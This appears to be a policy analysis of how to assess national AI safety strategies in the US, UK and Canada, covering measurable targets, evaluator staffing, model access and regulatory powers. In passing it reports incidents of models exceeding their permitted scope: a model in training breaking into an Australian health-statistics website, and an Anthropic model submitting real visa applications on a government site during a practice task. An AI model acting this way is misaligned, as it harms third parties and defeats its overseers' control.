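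The American count is good evidence that the plan prompted a lot of activity. It also shows that agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and worse on those that needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement from companies and foreign governments.

The share of recommendations completed can't show whether Americans are safer, partly because every recommendation has equal weight. Filing comments on a proposed rule about deepfakes in court counts as much as testing whether a frontier model can help build a biological weapon. If agencies did nothing about the 23 recommendations on safety but finished the other 80, the plan would be 78 per cent complete.

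The "not publicly verifiable" category is also ambiguous, because it combines work that never started with work that officials keep secret. Some secrecy is likely in national security testing, so a third of the plan may be further along than it looks, or may never have started.

Even completed work may have no effect on harm. By August 2026 CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with the British institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center rightly treats these as proof of a working evaluation programme, but it found no public record of how agencies use the results. It suggests that confusion in the AI industry about what benchmarks mean could explain the gap. That may be so, but if a plan had named the decisions each test should inform, the gap would have been easier to notice and agencies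 would have had more trouble justifying it.

Biosecurity is the clearest case of a safety recommendation without a visible result. Since 2024, a federal framework has required recipients of life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The Action Plan called for replacing voluntary attestation with enforcement and for giving suppliers a way to share information about suspicious customers. A year later, the Wilson Center found neither, although it acknowledged that some work might not be public. The plan set no deadline, so these measures can't be called overdue.

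For the next review, the Wilson Center wants evidence of results, such as trained workers, faster permits and working data centres. It also wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Both would make the plan easier to judge. But nearly all the results the Center proposes to measure are economic, so readers would still learn little from the review about whether frontier models had become less dangerous.

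### Canada's strategy

Canada's government sets numerical targets, mostly for jobs, training and the use of AI. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published in June as *AI for All*, puts protection from AI harms first among its six pillars, but almost all of its performance measures are in the other five.

| Commitment | Starting value | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
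| Businesses using AI | 12% | 60% | 2034 |
| AI-related jobs and placements for young Canadians | None given | Up to 90,000 | 2031 |
| New jobs through AI adoption | None given | "Up to" or "over" 250,000 | 2031 |
| School educators trained in AI | About 1,500, implied by a promise to double it | More than 3,000 | None given |
| Post-secondary students reached by AI training | None given | 1 million | None given |
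| Expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None given | None given, but $50 million in funding | None given |
| New privacy and online safety laws | None given | The laws themselves | None given |
| Protecting critical systems from threats from advanced AI | None given | None given | None given |

The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) calls the document "light on timelines and details". That is too harsh on the business adoption target, which has a starting value, a number and a date, but it understates the problem with the protection goals. The government promises $50 million for the safety institute to track risks, do research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of models, but doesn't commit the institute to testing a particular number of models or publishing by a particular date. It also promises to work with frontier AI companies to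 protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats, but doesn't indicate how to tell whether they are protected.

Although prevented harm is hard to measure, the government could have set output targets for safety, as it did for educators. For example, it could have committed to testing 15 frontier models by the end of 2027 and publishing a summary of each within 60 days. It could also have promised to introduce its privacy bill by a given month.

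The economic targets are also loosely worded. Creating 20,000 jobs and placements for young people would meet the target of "up to 90,000". The larger jobs figure is "up to" 250,000 in one part of the strategy and a projection of "over" 250,000 in another, so 200,000 new jobs would satisfy one version and fall short of the other. The adoption target depends on what counts as adoption. The 12 per cent figure comes from Statistics Canada and counts businesses that used AI to produce goods or services, while the 2034 goal is for 60 per cent to have "adopted AI tools", which could mean less. According to the strategy, nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already experimented with generative AI, so a future government that counted experiments as adoption would be most of the way to its target.

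A target for training also doesn't show whether the training works. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) used a language model to simulate 3,200 adults, based on real survey data about Canadians' skills and circumstances, and had them rate 20 policies from the strategy. In the simulation, 99.5 per cent of the ratings for support were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 35.9 per cent of the ratings for how effectively the policies would improve adults' understanding of AI. The researchers say that these are not estimates of Canadian public opinion, and language models may misrepresent the people they imitate. The study is useful mainly as a reminder to ask what people learned, as well as how many the programme reached.

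### Turning a slogan into a measure

Suppose a minister promises that "no dangerous model is released unchecked". Most people would agree with this, but nobody could show that the government had broken the promise, because its terms are undefined. Officials need the checks to find out which models are dangerous, so the rule has to cover a wider group of models that they can identify beforehand. "Released" and "unchecked" need definitions too. Otherwise, a developer could call a launch a "preview", and an institute could count a few hours of testing as a check.

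An assessable version, with invented figures, might read as follows.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any general-purpose model that scores at least as high on the safety institute's cyber and biology tests as the best model available a year earlier |
| Release | Giving anyone outside the developer access, through a website, a paid service or a download |
| Check | At least 30 working days of testing by the institute for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, with safeguards on and off, and written findings before release |
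| Measure | Share of covered models released in the year that had a completed check |
| Starting value | 45% in 2026 (9 of 20 models) |
| Target and date | 80% in 2027 and 100% in 2028 |
| Data owner | The institute keeps the register, and the national audit office compares it with its own list of releases |
| Consequence if missed | Within 30 days, the minister explains the failure to parliament and introduces a bill to make checks compulsory |

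If the institute knows only about the models that developers report, a developer can avoid the check by not reporting its model, and the score stays at 100 per cent. The audit office's list is meant to address this weakness. Compiled independently from company announcements and download sites, it would include most unreported models.

The United States has something close to the minister's promise but has published too little for anyone to fill in the table. An executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August. A month later the administration had still not released the voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell which models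 it covers or what counts as a test. Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models, while California and New York require only disclosure, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

### Models that stay inside the company

The invented government could reach 100 per cent in 2028 and still leave some of the most capable models untested. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and lets its own staff use it to write software and run experiments. In September it gives the model to the institute for 30 working days of testing, and in November it releases the model to the public. The model counts as tested, although the company had used it for about eight months before anyone outside examined it. If the company never releases the model, it is left out of the calculation altogether.

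The measure counts only released models, but some risks don't depend on release. The OpenAI model that broke into the Australian health-statistics website was still in training, so that intrusion could have happened even with a perfect score. Suppose developers release 20 covered models in 2028, all of them checked, and use another eight only internally, with no checks. The official score would be 100 per cent, but the institute would have checked only 20 of the 28 covered models in use, or 71 per cent.

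The obvious fix is to require the check before a model's first substantial use, inside or outside the company. The government could define this as use by more than 50 employees, or any use in which the model can reach the internet. The new measure would be closer to what the minister meant, but harder to verify. Journalists and auditors can see a public launch, but only the company knows which models its staff are using. Without a right to inspect company records, the audit office would have to take developers' word for how many models they had. The 50-employee rule would also tempt companies to avoid the check by giving a powerful model to 50 or fewer employees. And a model can do damage during training, before any employee uses it, so the institute would have to test unfinished versions as well.

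The measure also doesn't show whether developers fix the faults that testing finds. A developer can receive a report listing serious faults, release the model the next day without fixing them, and still help the government reach its target. The government therefore needs a companion measure, such as the share of serious faults that the developer has fixed by the time the institute tests again. This measures an early outcome and is closer to the harm that the strategy is meant to prevent.

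### Do targets distort safety work?

Some people who run safety programmes would object to using performance measures at all. When a number becomes a target, people work to improve the number, and it stops being a good guide to what it once measured. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Safety testing looks especially vulnerable because much of its value lies in noticing dangers that nobody thought to list.

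The invented institute, for example, has ten evaluators who each work 48 weeks a year, which gives it 480 weeks of testing time. In 2026 it checked nine models and could spend about 53 of those weeks on each. To check 20 models with the same staff, it would have to cut this to 24 weeks each. Its score would more than double, but the evaluators would find fewer of the subtle faults, and research into new kinds of risk might stop because it adds nothing to the score. A director who wanted to keep investigating one worrying model for six months would have to explain why the institute missed its target.

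The best safeguard is to use several measures, so that a shortcut taken to improve one shows up in another. The government could also publish the median testing time per model, the share of serious faults repaired, and the number of serious faults that outside researchers found after the institute had finished testing. Rushed tests would improve the main score but make the other figures worse.

The institute could still manipulate all of these measures if it kept the only records, so outsiders must check them. Suppose auditors choose four of the 20 models at random and have independent experts repeat the tests. If the institute skimped on testing five models, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (15 × 14 × 13 × 12)/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or about 72 per cent. If it skimped on only one, the chance is 20 per cent. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to expose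 repeated corner-cutting than a single bad test. At 24 evaluator-weeks each, four repeat tests would also take two evaluators about a year, equivalent to a fifth of the institute's own capacity.

So the reply limits the distortion without removing it, and a small institute can track only a few measures. It should keep part of its budget free of targets, for research into risks that nobody has defined yet. But officials would still be tempted to do what looks good if numerical targets were abandoned. The Action Plan had none, and the Wilson Center still found that agencies had made the most progress on tasks they could complete by publishing a document.

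## Money, staff and access to models

A government that promises to test frontier models needs money, skilled staff, computing power, and access to the models before release. A shortage of any one can hold up the testing. The hypothetical institute in the last section, for example, had to test more models with the same ten evaluators.

### What each resource is for

Money pays for salaries, computing, secure buildings and outside experts. It is the easiest of the four to announce, and its announcement is the least useful for predicting what will happen.

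An institute needs skilled staff to find out what a model can do. To test whether a model can help someone break into a power company, the institute needs one person who knows how such break-ins work and another who can build a simulated network for the model to attack. A test on engineered viruses needs a virologist, perhaps with a security clearance. These specialists can't easily replace one another, so an institute with 50 software engineers and no virologist has a serious gap that doesn't show in its headcount.

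A model that can work on a problem for hours may succeed only if testers have enough computing power to let it run that long and try many times. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate models they test cheaply, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks and the model gets ten attempts at each. At £5 an attempt, the test costs £5,000. If longer attempts cost £500 each, it costs £500,000, and testing 20 models a year would cost £10 million. A plan could therefore pay for evaluators but leave them unable to run the most informative tests.

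Evaluators' access to models varies in depth and timing. A developer might give them only the product that customers will use, with its safeguards on, or it might add a version with the safeguards removed or records of how it trained the model. Evaluators who get a model two months before launch can find a fault, report it and test the repair, while those who get it three days before may only have time to confirm that the software runs.

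### From an announcement to a finished test

In October 2026, the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Officials still have to release the money and create posts. Managers then have to fill them, security staff have to vet the recruits, and developers have to hand over their models. If each of these five steps lost a fifth of the remaining capacity, the institute would end up with about a third of what it planned (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

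A filled post is better evidence than a budget because the government has already used the money to hire someone. A completed model test is better still, since it also required computing power and a developer's cooperation. But the number of tests doesn't show how thorough they were, and filled posts and completed tests are evidence only of what a government has done so far. An assessor still needs the budget to judge the years ahead, because an institute with 100 staff may have only one more year of funding.

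In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister described the same problem with early laws protecting children in factories, which achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them (Narayan, 2026). Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

On 14 October 2026, GAO published an audit of "Responsible AI", the US Defense Department's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) oversees this work. The CDAO's office includes a Responsible AI Division, which deals with the military's own use of AI and is not a public tester of frontier models. The case is useful because auditors compared the posts the department authorised with the posts it filled.

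The department's 2022 implementation plan contained 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to a part of the department. It left the armed services and defence agencies to find the people and resources for their own share. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit. Military Times reports how much of this was in place by 2026.

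| What the department set up or planned | What auditors found |
|---|---|
| 10 authorised posts | 3 filled in February 2026 |
| 64 lines of effort | 29 incomplete in April 2026 |
| A working council to coordinate the effort | No meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, and still no charter |

The empty posts don't fully explain the unfinished work. Seven in ten posts were vacant, but fewer than half of the lines of effort were incomplete, partly because much of the work belonged to other organisations. Counting lines of effort also gives each one equal weight. One of the first to be finished required each organisation to name or hire a lead for responsible AI, which is much easier than monitoring a weapon in use.

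The council's lapse is more directly connected to the shortage. CDAO officials told the auditors that the division had not organised meetings because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. While the council was not meeting, four parts of the department had problems that they thought more collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and that the Air Force struggled to learn from others' practices while it built its own oversight system.

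By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for every filled post in the division. GAO surveyed ten organisations about one use each. Officials for four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials for three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten cases can't show how common the problems are among all 378. They also can't show that a full team would have prevented the problems, although officials said more access to expertise would help.

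GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations. KJZZ found that it had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. The hiring plans are more worrying, because CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, after the department moved it under the research and engineering chief in August 2025. Until the department advertises the posts, its agreement is weak evidence that it will fill them.

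Congress may also have to press for older changes. In December 2023, GAO found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce, and so couldn't forecast how many more people it would need. GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department to put someone in charge of identifying that workforce and to set a timeline for doing so.

A defender of the department could argue that its priorities changed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", apparently meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as intended. If that is the policy, the department may have chosen to leave the posts vacant. GAO, however, says responsible AI is supposed to speed up adoption, because soldiers will start using systems sooner if they trust them. Either way, the figure of ten authorised posts is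 useful to an assessor, because without it three people might have looked like a small team at full strength.

### What the British and American institutes publish

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department also lists £240 million for the institute in a research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The £120 million announced in October would raise the average to £90 million if it covers the same four years. But neither The Straits Times nor Professional Security's *Budget comments* gives the period the money covers, so the increase in any one year could be larger or smaller.

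"More than 100" is a minimum, so changes in staffing are hard to track. The institute's website gives the figure as "100+", and Narayan was still using "over a hundred" in October. The institute could have hired 40 people or lost ten in the meantime without making any of these statements false. Technical staff also built Inspect, a free software platform for running AI evaluations, and some do research, so the figure doesn't show how many people are available to test the next model.

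Access is even harder to assess. An older AISI page claims "priority access to top models", and the department's summary of the year mentions the access agreements without giving their terms. A reader can't tell from either how many days before release the evaluators get a model, which safeguards the developer removes, or what happens if the developer changes its mind. According to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report by the Emirates news agency WAM, the government said in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This is good evidence that the institute had some access then and that officials had to negotiate for it.

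Official figures on staff and budget are harder to find for CAISI, the American centre. Its best-known figure is still its count of more than 40 completed evaluations, which doesn't show how many people did the work, how much computing they used or how long they had. The count also can't be compared directly with the British total of more than 30 models, since one model can go through several evaluations. Like the British institute, CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers.

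In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, Britain's AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks. That may well be true, but checking it would require comparable figures from CAISI and every other institute.

Both governments could make their institutes much easier to judge by publishing a few numbers each year:

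- evaluators in post, and vacancies
- spending on staff and on computing
- models the institute asked for, and models it received
- the median number of working days between receiving a model and its release

These totals would not help an attacker much. The Pentagon audit includes similar staffing figures, even though the office works on military AI.

### How many testers are enough

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and a proper test of each takes 30 staff-weeks, the equivalent of five people working for six weeks. To test them all, the institute needs 20 × 30 = 600 staff-weeks a year. If each evaluator has 45 weeks a year for testing after holidays and training, the institute needs about 13 evaluators (600 ÷ 45).

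Now suppose releases double in 2028. The institute needs 1,200 staff-weeks, or about 27 people. Its director notices in January and starts recruiting at once, but advertising, interviews, notice periods and security vetting take a year.

| Year | Releases | Staff-weeks needed | Evaluators in post | Staff-weeks available | Models fully tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 600 | About 13 | 600 | 100% |
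| 2028 | 40 | 1,200 | About 13 | 600 | 50% |
| 2029, if releases stay at 40 | 40 | 1,200 | About 27 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 2029, if releases double again | 80 | 2,400 | About 27 | 1,200 | 50% |

In 2028 the director can test 20 models properly and skip the other 20, or give all 40 half the testing time they need. The new recruits can't make up for the missed testing a year later, because the models will already be in use.

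If releases keep doubling every year and recruitment takes a year, the institute will only ever test half the models, even if it doubles its staff every year and spends its whole budget. In general, if releases grow by a factor of *g* each year and recruits arrive *L* years after they are needed, the institute can fully test a share of 1/*g*ᴸ. With releases doubling, cutting the recruitment delay to six months would raise the share from 50 per cent to about 71 per cent. If releases grew by half each year instead, a one-year delay would leave the share at 67 per cent.

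The director could avoid the gap by hiring ahead of demand, starting in January 2027 for the models expected in 2028. That means asking the finance ministry to pay for 14 people who have no models to test yet. If the forecast were wrong and releases stayed at 20, the institute would have 600 spare staff-weeks, which it could use for longer tests or research into new risks. Hiring too few people is usually the worse mistake, because it would leave 20 models without a proper test.

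Better tools could also reduce the need for more staff. If software like Inspect cut a test from 30 staff-weeks to 15, the original 13 people could cover all 40 models. But an assessor shouldn't count on this without evidence, because more capable models also have more dangerous skills to test.

Annual averages also hide busy months. With 13 evaluators, the institute can run only two five-person tests at once. If three developers plan to launch in the same month, one has to wait about six weeks or release its model without a full test. A company that has agreed to testing voluntarily may not want to wait while its rivals launch.

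### Would more money solve the problem?

The institute in the example fell behind because recruitment took a year, and a larger budget in January 2028 would not have added any staff that month. Extra staff still need funding, but the amount looks small. If an evaluator costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, the extra staff needed in 2028 on the figures above would cost about £2.7 million. That is just over 2 per cent of the £120 million that Britain announced, so a government would have little excuse for refusing to spend it.

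Recruitment is slow partly because AI companies want many of the same people and can usually pay them more. Suppose, again with invented salaries, that an institute pays £120,000 and a company offers £400,000. Matching the offer would cost about £7.6 million extra a year for 27 evaluators, and £28 million for 100 technical staff, which is nearly half of the British institute's average yearly funding before the October increase. A government could afford this for a small team, but other civil servants might object and the company could raise its offer.

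An institute can also test less when staff leave for better pay. If a fifth of the evaluators resign each year and each replacement takes a year to arrive, about 83 per cent of the posts are filled at any time. The institute with 13 posts would then have 11 people and could test about 17 of its 20 models, even with a full budget.

Governments can still recruit experts despite the pay gap. The British institute, AISI, says its leaders include people who used to lead teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was founded in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2026. In its job advert, it promotes benefits other than pay, such as direct lines to the prime minister's office. Some experts will accept less money for that influence, or because they think the work matters, but there may not be enough of them for every public body that wants one.

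New spending can make this competition worse. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's cyber defences, Professional Security reports. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. These bodies will want many of the skills that the AI Security Institute needs. If the agentic security unit hires ten of the institute's cyber experts, ministers can point to ten filled posts even though the country has no more experts than before.

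Companies' consent is a harder limit, because an institute without legal powers can't overcome a refusal by spending more. Suppose the institute has 27 evaluators, enough to test all 40 models, but developers withhold ten of them. It can test at most 30 before release, even if it doubles its staff. Once anyone can download a model, the institute can study it without permission, but by then the developer can't recall the copies.

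A developer can also cooperate but provide access too late for adequate testing. If it hands over a model five working days before launch, the usual team of five can do five staff-weeks of work instead of the 30 it could do in six weeks. Assigning 30 people for that week wouldn't make up for the lost time, because some tests depend on the results of earlier ones and the developer would have no time before launch to fix the problems they found.

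Even paying customers may not get the access they need. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent to the Pentagon survey complained that companies weren't transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. A large customer can refuse to buy until the supplier reveals more, but a safety institute has less leverage because it doesn't buy the models it tests.

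Money can indirectly make developers more likely to agree to share their models. An institute with good staff and enough computing power will find more of the serious faults that a developer's own staff missed, which gives the developer a reason to share its model early. That reason is weakest when the developer is rushing to launch before a competitor or already suspects that the results will be bad.

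## Who decides, and with what powers

When a developer refuses to hand over a model, the government's options depend on which official has to respond and what the law allows that official to do. A strategy can list many agencies without specifying either.

### A test for roles and powers

A role is a responsibility held by a particular person or body. A power is the legal ability to compel someone, for example to make a developer delay a launch. Coordination covers how agencies share work and who settles their disagreements.

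Suppose a government makes its health ministry responsible for protecting hospitals from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The ministry learns that a new model can break into patient records, but it has no authority over the developer and can only ask for a delay. The trade ministry could block foreign sales of the model, but nobody has told it to use that power for safety, and its minister is keen on exports. Unless someone with authority over both ministries settles the dispute in time, the developer will launch the model as planned.

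GAO's six desirable characteristics cover who leads and how agencies resolve conflicts, but they include no separate element for legal powers over private companies. A strategy could therefore score well on roles even if the lead agency lacked the legal powers to do its job.

An assessor can test a strategy by asking, for a named event, who must act, by when, and under what authority. The strategy should name a specific office, because if it names only "the government", each part of the government can leave the job to another. The deadline should run from a moment that an outsider could establish afterwards, such as the time of an email. The authority may be a statute, a contract or a promise, and the assessor should record which, because a court won't enforce a political promise. The strategy should also require the office to act, because an official who is only permitted to act breaks no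 rule by doing nothing.

A commitment to "work with industry to respond swiftly to emerging risks" doesn't specify who must do what, or by when. A law would specify all of this if, for example, it required a developer's chief executive to notify a regulator within 24 hours of confirming a serious fault.

### What British officials cannot compel

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The table groups them by the kind of power that is missing. The committee did not group them this way.

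| What officials cannot do, or cannot do well | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Set limits | No definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Find out what models can do and what has gone wrong | No statutory powers to access models; no independent verification of developers' safety claims; no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Impose conditions before deployment | Weak controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment; no mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessment of high-risk systems |
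| Stop a developer | No powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment; too few safeguards for models whose release is irreversible |
| Put things right afterwards | Inadequate liability arrangements and routes to redress |

Four of the ten gaps concern information, and the other powers depend on it, because a regulator can't halt a model it doesn't know about. Whistleblowers matter most for models that a company uses only internally, since its staff may be the only people who know about them. The Society for Computers & Law reports that former employees told the MPs that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

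Developers can't reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely, so the committee wants safeguards to apply during development as well as at deployment. It also wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially.

In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in a written parliamentary answer that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That suits a tool for reading X-rays, because a medical regulator can examine how hospitals use it. But an unreleased frontier model isn't used outside the company developing it, so it isn't obvious that any sector regulator is responsible for it.

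The committee doesn't expect one Act to close every gap. It wants its AI Safety and Security Bill to be part of a strategy that joins existing and new laws and combines five approaches:

- targeted action
- duties to prevent harm
- a clear liability regime
- criminal penalties for misusing AI to cause harm
- an international convention

These approaches take effect at different times. Liability works mainly through the threat of paying later. That threat gives a developer worth £50 billion good reason to avoid a £10 million loss, but weaker reason to avoid a £1 trillion disaster, because it could never pay the full bill. For the worst harms, a government has to rely more on duties that apply beforehand. Liability also needs clear rules about who pays. If a hospital loses patient records through a fault in a model, the hospital, the firm that sold it the software or the model's developer could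 be responsible. The committee wants ministers to clarify how responsibility is divided among them.

The committee would keep the new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. Firms, Parliament and the public would be entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, who acts on a breach, and how a developer can challenge a decision. The appeals process affects how soon enforcement takes effect, because a developer that could keep selling its model during a six-month appeal would have little to fear from an order to withdraw it.

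By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply is due by about 18 January 2027. The most important part will be whether ministers accept the need for compulsory powers, since they could agree with most of the committee's diagnosis and still prefer voluntary arrangements.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, that he would set up and chair an AI Cabinet Committee (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. This one could help fix the lack of coordination criticised by the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Responsibility for AI already crosses departments. A letter from Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, lists Narayan as a minister in both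 the Cabinet Office and the business department.

The new committee can decide which department leads and settle disputes between departments, but it has no legal authority over developers. It could approve a Bill to create that authority, but until Parliament passes one, Burnham is relying on consent. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. The committee also has to keep meeting, and not lapse for months as the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did.

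### American orders and promises

In 2025 GAO counted 94 federal requirements on AI and ten bodies with oversight or advisory roles, but the count doesn't show who would act in an emergency. Any two of these bodies could disagree, or each could assume that the other was dealing with the problem.

Executive Order 14409, the frontier AI order with the classified cyber threshold, provides for government access to advanced models before release. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes this access as voluntary and links the order to alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose new duties on private companies. This order requires officials to be ready to receive a model but lets the developer decide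 whether to share it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by their boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance made clear that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

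The accord became easier to assess on 3 December, when officials and the companies set dates. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter |
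| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

On 1 January an outsider can ask each company to name its auditor. The safety recommendations in the AI Action Plan have no dates, so nobody can check them this way. The promise about boards is looser, because a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed would still have kept the promise. All the milestones concern the companies' own arrangements. Each company hires its own auditor, and no milestone sets a deadline for telling the government about a dangerous model.

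### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. Hindustan Times reports that the charter lists David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants.

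The four leaders divided the work at their first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Leader | Main job | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Implementing the accord, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Incident reporting and response |
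| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

The roles are clear, but the powers are harder to establish, partly because the public learned about the charter from copies that newspapers obtained. When Trump announced the group, the White House released no official details of its powers, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, a summary of a Deutsche Welle report. Clayton has since said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both can enforce existing law, but that may not help if a developer finds a dangerous capability and has broken no law.

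The group's leaders have nevertheless spoken as if they could compel developers. In October they warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Yet under its reported charter, the group is to examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. This suggests that federal law does not already impose a general duty to do so.

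Pressure can still work. In tests between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website. Anthropic itself reported this to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

According to MeriTalk, Clayton said in a television interview on 17 October that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. A company that values its relations with Washington has good reasons to comply, but a refusal would show how much authority officials have to enforce the request.

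The Justice Department has its own task force to stop its offices from pursuing conflicting cases. Prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks them to, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This helps coordinate cases, but only within the department. A dispute between the Justice Department and the FTC would presumably go to the committee led by Ferguson, who also chairs the FTC.

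### When the 120 days began

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, but accounts differ on when that period began. MeriTalk dates the group's creation to the announcement on 4 October, which would put the deadline on 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the period began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which would put the deadline on 12 February. The later date has better support because, in the White House's own account of that meeting, the task force formally established the group for 120 days.

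That wording may mean that the group itself lasts only 120 days. If so, someone else will have to run the incident-reporting system from mid-February, which matters more than the 11-day difference. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, made a related criticism when she told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

Other agencies published the first guidance. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, Hoefer reports. The task force has commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered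 cyberattacks*, so the standards were still unfinished a month after he took on the job. The dates for the accord followed in December, with the final report still to come.

### The same event in both countries

Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a developer's testers confirm that a model can break into a widely used hospital records system without human help. The developer plans to release the model three weeks later, on 1 February. The table applies the test to the arrangements as of early December 2026.

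| Step | United Kingdom | United States, federal level |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the government | The developer, with no general legal duty or deadline | The developer, "immediately" if this counts as an incident, but under political pressure |
| Test the model independently | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The federal testing centre, CAISSI, if the developer agrees; the company's own external auditor, under the accord |
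| Decide whether the model is safe to release | The developer | The developer |
| Block the release if officials disagree | No body with a specific power | No body with a general power, though export controls could restrict foreign access |
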